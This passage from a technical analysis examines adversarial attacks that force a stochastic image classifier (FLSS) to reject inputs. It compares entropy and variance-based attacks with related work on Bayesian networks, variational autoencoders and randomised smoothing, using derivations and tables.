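With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln 10\approx2.30$ nats for ten classes, when every class has the same share. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) uses it alongside another measure of uncertainty, the largest class probability. FLSS's rule resembles the largest-probability measure, since it depends only on the vote share of the leading class. The two measures often rise and fall together, but they can also rank two images in opposite orders:

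| Votes | Entropy of the vote shares, nats | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.69 | Accepted |
| 32, 32, 32 and 4 | 1.22 | Rejected |
| 33, with the rest spread evenly over nine classes | 2.11 | Accepted |
| 10 for every class | 2.30 | Rejected |

The two middle rows are the extreme cases. Rejected vote counts have an entropy of at least 1.22 nats, and accepted ones have at most about 2.11. Between those values, which cover 38% of the scale, entropy alone does not determine whether a count is accepted or rejected. On CIFAR-100 this range is wider, from about 1.55 to 3.84 nats out of a possible 4.61.

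A surrogate could match the rejection rule more closely. Chen and colleagues lower the network's largest class probability to cause rejections, although they designed that attack for a defence without sampled votes. Against FLSS, an attacker could sharpen each of the 100 predictions until it was close to a vote for one class, average them, and lower the largest averaged class probability. None of the rejection attacks that Addepalli and colleagues report works this way.

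### Flat predictions and conflicting predictions

Entropy and votes also differ because the network produces probabilities and the vote discards most of the information in them. Averaging the probabilities over the noise gives $\bar p(x)=\mathbb E_\epsilon[C(x,\epsilon)]$, and the entropy of this average is the predictive entropy. In practice, a system estimates the predictive entropy from repeated runs. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* usually uses 50 runs for networks with random weights.

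Predictive entropy is high when single predictions are flat, when they conflict with one another, or both. To separate these causes, replace the first $\bar p_k$ in $-\sum_k\bar p_k\ln\bar p_k$ with $\mathbb E_\epsilon[C_k]$, then add and subtract $\ln C_k$ inside the expectation. The result is

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[H(C(x,\epsilon))\big]}_{\text{mean entropy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[KL(C(x,\epsilon)\parallel\bar p)\big]}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

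The mean entropy measures how flat the individual predictions are. The mutual information measures how much the noise changes them, and it is zero when every draw produces the same probabilities.

The table below applies this split to four invented sets of 100 predictions over ten classes. In the nearly flat predictions, the favoured class has a probability of 0.109 and every other class has 0.099.

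| The 100 predictions | Mean entropy | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, half "dog" and half "cat" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Accepted |
| Certain, split evenly over four classes | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | Rejected |
| Nearly flat, all favouring "dog" | 2.302 | 0 | 2.302 | Accepted |
| Nearly flat, each class favoured ten times | 2.302 | below 0.001 | 2.303 | Rejected |

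When all 100 nearly flat predictions give "dog" the highest probability, the predictive entropy is within 0.0005 nats of its maximum, so an attack that maximises entropy can barely increase it further. But "dog" still gets all 100 votes, so the system accepts the image with the highest possible confidence.

Targeting mutual information alone would not close the gap. In the last row the votes are spread as widely as possible, but the mutual information is only about 0.0004 nats, far less than in the first row, where the system accepts the image. Each vote depends only on which class has the highest probability, not by how much, so a tiny difference in probability can decide all 100 votes.

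### Maximising the entropy of the output

Addepalli and colleagues' RA1 attack uses PGD to find a change within 8/255 that maximises the entropy of the network's output. They expected flatter outputs to make the sampled predictions more varied. Like most of their attacks on FLSS, RA1 draws the noise once in each forward pass, so its objective is the entropy of a single noisy prediction, $H(C(x',\epsilon))$, which corresponds to the mean entropy in the split above. This objective does not directly reward disagreement between draws, and the flat predictions that all favour "dog" would nearly maximise it.

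It still forced many rejections, probably because noise can more easily change the top class when the classes have nearly equal probabilities, and FLSS doubles the spread of its noise at test time. A network whose flat predictions consistently favoured one class would resist the attack, but the results suggest that this did not usually happen with FLSS.

The results below are for the class-balanced subset of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ordinary PGD for comparison. All values are percentages.

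| Attack | What it optimises | FC | FW | Accuracy on accepted inputs | MPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA1 | High entropy | 45.8 | 8.6 | 84.19 | 50.8 |
| RA2 | High entropy and a high probability for the true class | 62.4 | 8.2 | 88.38 | 33.3 |
| RA3 | A random target class for each of 100 samples | 59.6 | 9.6 | 86.12 | 34.6 |
| PGD | Misclassification | 42.4 | 20.5 | 67.40 | 43.6 |

RA1 has the highest MPR of any attack tested, 1.3 points above the combined result of the six attacks in the main evaluation. FLSS rejects about 24.5% of unaltered images, so RA1 raises the rejection rate by roughly 26 points, compared with 19 for PGD.

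Many of those rejections discarded correct answers. Under RA1, the vote was correct on 66.8% of images before the threshold was applied, but only 45.8% were both correct and accepted. If each image is counted once, the rejection rule withheld correct answers on 21.0% of images, about twice the 10.9% under PGD.

Most of the wrong acceptances under RA1 may be mistakes that the system would have made anyway. The reported accuracy on clean images implies that FLSS wrongly accepts about 7.8% of the full test set without any attack. RA1's FW of 8.6 is less than a point higher, and that difference is smaller than the sampling error on 1,000 images.

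### Asking for the true class as well

RA2 also maximises entropy, but adds a term that minimises the cross-entropy loss for the true class $y$. If $\lambda$ is the weight on that term, the attacker maximises

$$H(p)+\lambda\ln p_y.$$

The addition cut MPR from 50.8% to 33.3%, only about nine points above the rate for unaltered images. RA2 had little effect on the predictions, since the vote was correct on 77.6% of images before rejection and FLSS achieves 77.68% on the full test set with no attack.

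On most images, the two terms push the true class's logit in opposite directions (logits are the scores that the network converts into probabilities). The gradient of the entropy with respect to this logit is $-p_y(\ln p_y+H)$, which is negative whenever $p_y$ is greater than $e^{-H}$. In that case, maximising entropy lowers the logit, while the cross-entropy term always raises it, with a gradient of $\lambda(1-p_y)$.

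For example, suppose the true class has a probability of 0.6 and the other nine classes share the remainder equally. The entropy is 1.55 nats, and its gradient pulls the true class's logit down with strength 0.62. With $\lambda=1$, the cross-entropy term pushes the logit up with strength 0.40, cancelling about two thirds of the downward pull. Once the true class's probability falls to about 0.48, the two forces are equal and the attack stops making progress.

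At this balance point, every other class has a probability of about 0.058. The prediction is quite uncertain, but the true class is still about eight times as probable as any other, and the noise would have to overcome that lead in at least 68 of the 100 draws before the system rejected the image. A smaller weight helps the attacker by narrowing the lead. With $\lambda=0.1$, the balance point gives the true class about 0.17 and every other class 0.092. But any positive weight leaves the true class ahead, so the image that best satisfies the objective is one the system will probably classify correctly.

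The extra term could help on images that the network already gets wrong. If "cat" has 60 votes for a photograph of a dog, moving some of them to "dog" breaks up the wrong majority and may get the image rejected. But the term would keep adding votes for "dog" after the image was rejected. An attacker could avoid this by stopping as soon as no class had more than 32 votes, or by switching the term off when the true class took the lead.

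### Giving every sample a random target

RA3 tries to create disagreement more directly. It draws 100 noisy predictions for an image, assigns each a random target class, and minimises the sum of their cross-entropy losses:

$$L_{\text{RA3}}=-\sum_{s=1}^{100}\ln C_{t_s}(x',\epsilon_s).$$

Here $t_s$ is the target for sample $s$. If the attack achieved its aim, the classifier would predict "cat" under one noise vector, "deer" under another, and so on, with about ten votes for each class.

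For one sample with probabilities $p_s$, the gradient of its loss with respect to the logits is $p_s-e_{t_s}$, where $e_{t_s}$ has a one at the target class and zeros elsewhere. The targets are random, and each of the ten classes is equally likely. Averaging over them replaces $e_{t_s}$ with the uniform vector $u$, which has 0.1 in every position:

$$\mathbb E_t[p_s-e_t]=p_s-u.$$

This is the gradient of the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the prediction. So on average, RA3 pushes every sample toward a uniform prediction, much as RA1 does, rather than different samples toward different classes.

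The random targets nearly cancel in a set of 100 samples, where each class is the target of about ten, with a standard deviation of three. All the samples come from the same altered image, so they share the mean feature vector $\mu(x')$. When the attack adds up the gradients that pass through $\mu$, a gradient towards "cat" from one sample largely offsets a gradient towards "deer" from another. The samples differ only in their noise, which the image can influence only through the spread $\sigma(x')$. The spread can stretch or shrink the noise along each feature, but it cannot send two similar noise vectors towards "cat" and "deer" to match their randomly assigned targets.

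Addepalli and colleagues suspected that inconsistency in the loss produced a weak gradient direction, which fits this derivation. If the attack redraws the targets at every step, their conflicting effects also average out over time. If it keeps the same pairs of noise vectors and targets, it may overfit to those pairs, but that would not help against a deployment that drew fresh noise.

Cancellation does not fully explain why RA3 forced so many fewer rejections than RA1, since both end up flattening the output. They also measure distance from flatness differently. Maximising entropy minimises $KL(p\parallel u)$, whereas RA3 minimises $KL(u\parallel p)$ on average. Suppose a prediction gives "dog" 0.60, "cat" 0.25, "horse" 0.10 and the other seven classes about 0.007 each. The attacks push the logits as follows, with positive numbers meaning up:

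| Class | Push from RA1 | Average push from RA3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| Cat | +0.06 | −0.15 |
| Horse | +0.12 | 0 |
| Each of the other seven | +0.03 | +0.09 |

RA3 lowers the probability of "cat" because it is already above 0.1, and raises the probabilities of the seven least likely classes. RA1 raises "cat" and "horse" as well. An attacker who wants a rejection can leave the strongest rivals with up to 32 votes each, so raising them first may require a smaller change to the image. This could explain part of RA1's advantage, though no experiment on FLSS has tested it.

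The description of RA3 also conflicts with the reported numbers. Addepalli and colleagues call it marginally weaker than both RA1 and RA2, but its reported MPR was 34.6%, against 33.3% for RA2. It also produced more wrong acceptances than RA2 and left fewer images in FC. The MPR difference is only 13 images in 1,000, so the two attacks were probably about equally weak. A fourth attempt, which raised the variance of the encoder's output, had an MPR of 31.6%.

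### More rejections, fewer wrong answers

FLSS rejects more images under RA1 than under PGD (45.6% versus 37.1%), but its FW is less than half as high under RA1. Compared with PGD, RA1 adds 8.5 points of rejections and removes 11.9 points of wrong acceptances, so it is the more damaging attack only if a rejection is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a wrong acceptance.

This condition is hard to meet in most uses of a rejection rule, since such systems are normally built on the assumption that declining to answer does less harm than answering wrongly. That can change if an attacker gains specifically from refusals. Someone trying to overload the people who check rejected images, or to make a service unusable, would prefer RA1.

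Changing the threshold cannot protect against both forced rejections and wrong answers. Addepalli and colleagues found that a higher threshold can raise accuracy on accepted images under attack, but it also rejects more clean images that the system had classified correctly. A higher threshold also makes forced rejections easier. At a threshold of 34, an attacker needs to spread the votes over only three classes instead of four. At 50, an even split between "dog" and "cat" is enough, and ordinary misclassification attacks pass near such splits before they reach a wrong answer. A lower threshold makes forced rejections harder but accepts wrong answers with fewer votes.

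The entropy attack raised MPR by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.3 on CIFAR-10, taking it from 65.61% under the six attacks in the main evaluation to 72.28%. About half of unaltered CIFAR-100 images are rejected anyway, so RA1 accounts for roughly 23 points of the MPR. Entropy predicts the decision less reliably on this dataset, as the wider undecided range shows, but the attack can scatter the votes across 99 wrong classes. Addepalli and colleagues report that accuracy remained high before and after rejection, as on CIFAR-10.

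### Mixing entropy with misclassification

More recent work has used entropy against defences that do not vote. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks' wrong predictions on attacked images often have low entropy, meaning high confidence. Across several attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, entropy tended to be lower when classification loss was higher. An attack aimed only at misclassification may therefore move an image away from the uncertain region where a classifier would reject it.

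FLSS only partly fits this pattern. PGD is designed to cause misclassification and has no term for uncertainty, yet it still causes many rejections. Adversarial training limits how far an attack can push an image within 8/255, so many attacks on FLSS probably leave the image between several classes, with no wrong class clearly ahead.

Ma and colleagues' defence changes the image before classifying it. It takes steps that first raise the prediction's entropy, to disrupt the attack, and then lower it, to restore a confident answer. The steps also reduce the loss on an auxiliary task, such as giving an image and its rotated copy the same label. To attack the defence with knowledge of how it works, Ma and colleagues maximised

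$$L_{\text{cls}}-L_{\text{aux}}+\sigma L_{\text{ent}},$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss, $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the loss on the auxiliary task, and $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy. In this formula $\sigma$ is the weight on entropy and has nothing to do with the spread of FLSS's features.

Increasing that weight made the attack stronger, then weaker. Ma and colleagues explain that the entropy gradient initially agrees with the classification gradient but diverges from it once entropy dominates. The condition from RA2 makes this explanation more precise. Maximising entropy lowers the true class's probability while that probability is above $e^{-H}$, which helps cause a misclassification. Below that level, maximising entropy raises the probability again, so a large weight can undo the attacker's progress.

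RA2 has the same conflict with the signs reversed. It is designed to keep the true class, so its two terms conflict while that class is likely and agree only after it has become unlikely. For most CIFAR-10 images, the true class is the most likely at the start, which suits Ma and colleagues' mixed attack but not RA2.

Ma and colleagues are too generous to their defence when they take the sensitivity to the weight as evidence that it is hard to exploit. A white-box attacker can try a range of weights and keep the best result for each image, so the attack's weakness at one end of the range offers little protection. Their own tests also include a much stronger attack, which runs for 1,000 steps, approximates the operations that gradients cannot pass through, and averages gradients from the intermediate images. Against it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.7% with a ResNet-18 and 20.5% with a larger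 network, compared with at least 58% for both under each of the standard attacks. These figures measure wrong answers only, because the defence never rejects an image.

### Attacks on the uncertainty of Bayesian networks

Bayesian neural networks are a closer comparison to FLSS. They have random weights and average their predictions over many possible weight settings, so a system that samples those settings is a stochastic classifier. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, directly attacked the uncertainty of such a network, which had two hidden layers of ten units each and was trained on MNIST. The attack could change an image by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 4.6 grey levels.

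To raise the entropy, one version of the attack pulls the average prediction towards the uniform vector:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|\bar p(x')-u\|_2^2.$$

The gradient is a product of two averages over the random weights: the distance from the target and the rate at which the average prediction changes with the pixels. Arce and colleagues estimate the two with separate sets of draws, because using the same draws for both would correlate their random errors and bias the result.

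Another version minimises $KL(u\parallel\bar p(x'))$. Arce and colleagues apply the divergence to the average prediction, whereas RA3's average objective applies it to each prediction and then averages the results. A set of confident predictions spread evenly over ten classes has a perfectly flat average, so it fully satisfies Arce and colleagues' objective. RA3's average objective would heavily penalise this set because no individual prediction is flat. Arce and colleagues' attack therefore rewards disagreement between predictions as well as flatness within them, but its objective still does not distinguish between the two.

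Both versions were highly effective. At the limit of 0.5, the entropy of the digit images rose so far that it was nearly useless for telling them from notMNIST, a set of letter images that the network was not trained on. The version based on the KL divergence worked better on the digits. Arce and colleagues also ran the attacks in reverse, to make the network confident about letters. Stronger changes kept lowering the entropy of the letters, but this took stronger changes than raising the entropy of the digits.

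They then simulated a system that answers only the inputs with the lowest entropy. The test set was half digits and half letters. Before the attack, the system had high accuracy because it answered mostly digits. The attack sharply reduced accuracy, whatever share of the inputs the system answered.

FLSS compares each image with a fixed threshold, so forcing it to reject one image does not affect its decision about the next. A system using this rule always answers a fixed share of its inputs, so it must accept another input in place of each digit an attack makes it reject. When half the inputs are letters, the replacement is often a letter, for which every answer is wrong. Raising the entropy of good inputs can therefore cause wrong acceptances among inputs the attacker never touched, and the trade-off seen with RA1 disappears.

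Simpler experiments by Arce and colleagues show when an attacker can increase a model's uncertainty. Using a linear model with two inputs, they tried to quadruple a prediction's variance without changing its mean. With 1,000 training examples, most of the variance came from randomness in the outcomes, which changing the inputs cannot affect. With only ten examples, the model's parameters were also uncertain, and the attack could raise the variance by moving inputs away from the training data. The attack also worked with 1,000 examples when the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then left large areas of the input space uncovered. Neighbouring pixels in an image are also strongly correlated, which may help explain why small changes were enough on MNIST.

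The attacks were less reliable when the attacker knew less. In the linear model, an attacker with different training data and different prior assumptions failed to raise the variance, whatever the size of the change. Attackers with partial knowledge did much better against a small Bayesian network that rated wines, unless they knew only the seven least informative of its eleven inputs. But those attackers were trying to double both the mean and the standard deviation, so part of their success may have come from moving the mean.

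One possible defence is to include attacks on uncertainty in training. Sournac and colleagues do this with a network that outputs an amount of evidence for its predictions. They use PGD to find the altered image that moves this evidence furthest from its original values, then train the network to keep both the class and the confidence stable. FLSS also keeps the features of attacked and clean images close together, but it trains only on images altered to raise the cross-entropy loss, not on images altered to maximise entropy, as in RA1.

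## Raising the variance of the encoder's output

The entropy attack targets the class probabilities at the end of the network. An attacker can also target an earlier output, the spread $\sigma(x)$ that the FLSS encoder produces alongside the mean $\mu(x)$. RA4, the last rejection attack that Addepalli and colleagues tried, looks for a change within 8/255 that maximises the variance of the encoder's output. They reasoned that more variable features could make the sampled predictions inconsistent and so cause more rejections.

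They describe the objective in words only. The plainest reading is a sum over the features:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\sum_{j=1}^{512}\sigma_j(x')^2.$$

This objective contains no random draw, because the image alone determines $\sigma$. Däubener and Fischer found that stochastic networks are more robust when the attacker's gradient varies more between draws. RA4's gradient doesn't vary, so noisy gradients can't explain a poor result.

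RA4 performed poorly, with an MPR of 31.6%, the lowest of the four rejection attacks. This was only about seven points above the estimated rate for unaltered images, whereas RA1's MPR was 26 points above it. Under RA4, FC was 60.4 and FW was 10.1, so accuracy on accepted inputs was 85.67%. Before rejection, the vote was correct on 73.8% of images, about four points below its accuracy on clean images.

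Addepalli and colleagues report that RA4 was weaker than the other attacks but do not explain why. The explanation below is an analysis of the FLSS design, not a finding of theirs. For RA4 to work, three things must be true:

1. A change within 8/255 can raise the encoder's variance substantially.
2. More variance in the features means more variance in the differences between class scores.
3. More variance in those differences brings the leading class down to 32 votes or fewer.

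### How far an image can move the spread

FLSS's training discourages large changes in the spread through $KL_2$, which ties the features of an attacked image to those of the clean original. If an attack multiplied every spread by $r$ and left the means alone, the standard formula would give

$$KL_2=256\,(r^2-1-2\ln r).$$

Raising every spread by 10% adds a penalty of about 5 nats, and doubling every spread adds about 413. By comparison, the cross-entropy loss of a uniform guess over ten classes is 2.3 nats. So if the training code sums over features as the formula does, training strongly favors stable spreads. Large increases in only a few spreads add much less, about 0.8 nats for each spread doubled.

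However, training applies this penalty only to images altered to raise the cross-entropy loss. An image altered to raise the variance may change the encoder's output in a way that training never covered. Addepalli and colleagues do not report how much RA4 changed $\sigma$, so the attack may have failed at this first step, raising the variance, or at a later one.

### From feature variance to votes

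The head in the main FLSS experiments is a single linear layer. It gives class $k$ a score $w_k\cdot h+b_k$, where $h$ is the noisy feature vector, and each draw votes for the class with the highest score. Suppose only "dog" and "cat" are in contention. The difference between their scores is a weighted sum of Gaussian features, so it is also Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$m=(w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{cat}})\cdot\mu+b_{\text{dog}}-b_{\text{cat}},\qquad s^2=4\sum_j(w_{\text{dog},j}-w_{\text{cat},j})^2\sigma_j^2.$$

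The factor of 4 comes from doubling the spread at test time. "Cat" gets a vote whenever the difference falls below zero, so its expected vote share is

$$q_{\text{cat}}=\Phi(-m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, derive the same expression for the error rate of a two-class network with Gaussian noise in its features.

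The formula for $s^2$ weights each feature's variance by how much the head's weights for the two classes differ on that feature. RA4's objective leaves out this weighting. In an example with $m=2$, a head has two features, and its weights for "dog" and "cat" differ by 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The spreads below already include the test-time doubling.

| Spread of first feature | Spread of second feature | Total variance | $s$ | Votes for "cat" |
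|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 17 | 1.08 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 17 | 4.00 | 30.9% |

The last two rows score equally well on RA4's objective, but "cat" gains less than one vote in a hundred in one row and almost 29 in the other. If the two weights on the second feature were identical, noise in that feature could not change any vote between these classes. FLSS has 512 features but, with ten classes, only nine independent differences between scores, so most directions in the feature space have no effect on the vote.

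Eustratiadis and colleagues built a defence on the same observation. Their network learns noise that is correlated across features, and training rewards variance along the head's weights:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{WCA}}=\sum_i\ln(w_i^{\top}\Sigma\, w_i),$$

where $\Sigma$ is here the covariance matrix of the noise. On CIFAR-10, their network kept 71.4% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 55.9% when the noise was independent in each feature, as it is in FLSS. Both had about 93% accuracy on clean images. The absolute figures are doubtful, because Square, an attack that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 49.0% while PGD with 100 restarts reduced it only to 71.2%. Gradient attacks have more information and should normally do better, so PGD probably overstates the robustness of this network.

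Their main theorem also runs against RA4's premise. If an attack can change the noiseless score difference by at most $\Delta$, it can raise the probability of misclassification by at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}}.$$

More variance along the weights therefore limits what an attacker can achieve by moving the mean. The theorem assumes the noise is the same for every image, so it does not cover an attacker who can change the variance.

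Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, went further and trained a network to make the variance of every feature as large as possible. It still classified 93.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a network with very noisy features can give mostly correct answers. The comparison with RA4 is loose, because this network's head learned alongside the noise, whereas RA4 raises the variance after training.

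### Why a noisier score may not cause a rejection

Even when the extra variance reaches the scores, the leading class may keep more than 32 votes. With two classes and $m=2$, raising $s$ from 1 to 2 and then 4 increases the runner-up's share from 2.3% to 15.9% and 30.9%. The share approaches 50% as $s$ grows but never passes it, so the leading class keeps its majority and the classifier doesn't reject the image, however large the variance.

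A rejection needs at least four classes to share the votes, so several other classes must have mean scores close to the top class's. The third column below shows the best case for the attacker, in which all nine other classes are equally close. It assumes that each class's score has independent noise of the same size. Again, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two scores.

| $s$, with $m=2$ | Leader's share, one rival | Leader's share, nine equal rivals |
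|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 69.1% | 25.3% |

With nine equal rivals, the leader falls to 32% when $s$ is about 3. An attacker would have to triple the spread of the noise if it started at $s=1$, or raise it by half if it started at $s=2$. Most photographs probably fall between the two columns, since a dog is usually easier to confuse with a cat than with a lorry. RA4's seven extra points may therefore come mostly from images that were already close to rejection.

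In the two-class formula, only the ratio $m/s$ matters, so halving the leader's advantage $m$ has the same effect as doubling the noise $s$. PGD and RA1 can reduce the advantage by moving the mean features. RA4 has no term for the mean, so a change that raises the variance could also increase $m$. An attack aimed at $m/s$ for the leader and its closest rivals would match the voting rule better than one aimed at total variance.

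### Networks trained without the KL terms

Addepalli and colleagues also retrained FLSS with each KL term removed or changed. They tested these networks with the six attacks from their main evaluation, not with RA4, so the results are only indirect evidence. The table below gives rejection rates on clean images, derived as before by assuming that each threshold used its full 10% allowance. The second column shows how much clean accuracy drops, before any rejection, when the system votes over noisy draws instead of using the mean vector alone.

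| Change to training | Clean accuracy lost to noise, points | Clean images rejected (derived), % | MPR, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 24.5 | 47.42 | 22.9 |
| $KL_1$ removed | 2.66 | 24.6 | 47.86 | 23.3 |
| $KL_1$ ten times stronger | 6.82 | 28.3 | 47.06 | 18.8 |
| $KL_2$ removed | 0.24 | 19.4 | 30.05 | 10.7 |
| $KL_2$ replaced | 0.92 | 20.2 | 49.58 | 29.3 |
| $KL_3$ removed | 1.41 | 23.0 | 46.08 | 23.1 |
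| $KL_4$ removed | 3.06 | 23.3 | 44.02 | 20.7 |

$KL_1$ pulls every spread towards one and every mean towards zero. Making it ten times stronger more than doubled the accuracy lost to noise, which suggests that the noise had become larger relative to the gaps between class scores. The network also rejected more clean images, but the attacks added fewer rejections than before. Removing $KL_1$ made almost no difference.

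Removing $KL_2$ made forced rejections much rarer, and FW rose from 33.69 to 50.98. By RA4's reasoning alone, rejections should have become easier to force, since nothing then tied the spread of an attacked image to that of the original. They probably became rarer because $KL_2$ also restrains the mean, and without it the attacks could move the mean far enough for the draws to agree on a wrong class. The experiment changed the restraints on the mean and the variance together, so it does not isolate the effect of the variance.

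The replacement for $KL_2$, with a weight of 0.1, pulled the features of attacked images towards a standard Gaussian instead of towards the features of the clean image. This version had the most forced rejections. A standard Gaussian has a mean of zero in every feature, where the average class scores differ only by the constants $b_k$. Attacked images may therefore have ended up with nearly equal scores for several classes, which a rejection requires according to the vote calculation.

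Removing $KL_3$ left forced rejections almost unchanged, and removing $KL_4$ reduced them slightly. Both terms reward consistent predictions, so removing them might have been expected to make the votes easier to scatter.

### Doubling the noise at test time

FLSS provides a rough test of what a successful variance attack would do. Doubling the spread at test time doubles $s$ and leaves $m$ unchanged, as RA4 would if it could double every spread without moving the means.

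On CIFAR-100, voting with the doubled spread classified 47.50% of clean images correctly before rejection, compared with 51.86% for the mean vector alone. The drop on CIFAR-10 was smaller. With a linear head, noise cannot change the expected winner when only two classes compete, so the losses must come mainly from images on which several classes compete and the noise affects their scores unequally. Such images should be more common with 100 classes.

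MPR was also higher with the doubled spread, but most of the increase came from clean images:

| Dataset and spread | Clean images rejected (derived), % | MPR, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 20.9 | 42.18 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10, doubled | 24.5 | 47.42 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-100, normal | 40.9 | 56.48 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100, doubled | 49.6 | 65.61 | 16.0 |

On CIFAR-100, MPR rose by 9.1 points, and 8.6 of those points came from rejections of unaltered images. The rejections added by the attacks barely changed on either dataset.

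The rows for the two spreads also use different rejection rules. Without rejection, Addepalli and colleagues list the same accuracies for the normal spread as for the mean vector alone, 80.51% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 50.64% under attack, so the normal-spread rows may describe a classifier with no noise at all. They also report that scaling the noise beyond a factor of two did not improve performance further.

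Addepalli and colleagues set the threshold separately for each version under the same 10% limit, which compensates for some of the extra noise. RA4 raises the noise after the threshold is fixed, so an attacker who actually doubled the spread could force more rejections than this comparison suggests.

### Attacks on the variance in variational autoencoders

Some attacks on uncertainty do the opposite of RA4. For example, the Minimum Variance Attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) lowers the variance of a model's predictions. The attacks most similar to RA4 target variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a random vector and then reconstruct the image from it. The encoders in these networks also output a mean and a variance.

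*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) describes the strongest attack on them at the time, which makes the encoder's output for an altered image match its output for a chosen target image $x_t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;KL\big(q(z|x+\delta)\parallel q(z|x_t)\big)+\lambda\|\delta\|_2.$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for image $x$. The attack raises the variance only if the target's variance is higher, but an attacker could choose such a target. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) introduces a "maximum damage" attack, which changes the encoder's mean and variance to push the reconstruction as far as possible from the original image.

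Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, compare two attacks meant to protect photographs from unwanted editing by image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which use a variational encoder. One shrinks the encoder's mean and variance towards zero. The other maximises the same divergence from a standard Gaussian that FLSS's $KL_1$ term minimises, which they expect to push both away from zero. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16 levels, twice the FLSS limit. Shrinking spoiled the edits more. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, the perceptual distance between the edited original and the edited attacked image was 0.617 for shrinking and 0.474 for the other attack. Shrinking also produced the larger distance with each of the other four prompts.

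However, the outward version is a poor test of raising the variance. The derivative of its objective with respect to $\sigma_i^2$ is $\tfrac12(1-1/\sigma_i^2)$, which is negative when the variance is below one, so maximising the objective lowers the variance of those features. Both versions also move the mean, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to the variance alone.

The two parts of the shrinking attack would work against each other on a voting classifier. Moving the mean features towards zero would tend to bring the class scores closer together, making the draws more likely to disagree, but reducing the spread would make them agree. To cause a rejection, an attacker would do better to shrink the means and keep the spread as large as possible.

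## Forcing a certified classifier to abstain

FLSS has no proof behind its threshold, so a stronger attack could always raise the rejection rate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a proof for randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image itself. It shows that no change below a certain size can alter the class that the noisy predictions favour. But the proof concerns the class that would win with infinitely many noisy copies, and a deployed system has only a limited number, so an attacker may be able to make it abstain without leaving the certified region.

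### What the certificate guarantees

Let $f$ be an ordinary image classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ predicts most often when the image carries Gaussian noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Write $A$ for the winning class on the clean image and $p_A(x)$ for the chance that one noisy copy of $x$ gets that class. If $p_A(x)$ is above one half, then $g(x+\delta)=A$ for every change $\delta$ whose Euclidean length is below

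$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A(x)\big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function $\Phi$.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier, meaning the one that loses the most votes for $A$ when the image moves by $\delta$. It turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The change then pushes the whole cloud of noisy copies straight at the boundary, by $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations. Every other base classifier does at least as well, so

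$$p_A(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A(x)\big)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives $R$, so the bound guarantees $A$ only slightly more than half of the votes near the edge of the certified region.

### Abstaining inside the certified radius

The deployed procedure, PREDICT, classifies $n$ noisy copies of the input and uses a two-sided binomial test on the counts of the two leading classes to check whether both could plausibly be equally likely. It returns the leading class if the test's p-value is at most $\alpha$, and otherwise abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, but this guarantee does not limit how often it abstains.

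In one respect, PREDICT's test is easier to push into a refusal than FLSS's rule. If 51 votes go to "dog" and 47 to "cat", PREDICT abstains, whereas the split passes FLSS's threshold. An attacker therefore needs to promote only one rival class, which ordinary misclassification attacks already do.

Take an image with two possible classes, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$. Its certified radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. With 100 draws and $\alpha=0.001$, PREDICT needs 67 votes for the leading class. The bound then gives the following worst case:

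| Length of the change | Chance of "A" per draw | Chance that PREDICT abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Almost zero |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | Below 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| 0.42 | 0.67 | 45% |
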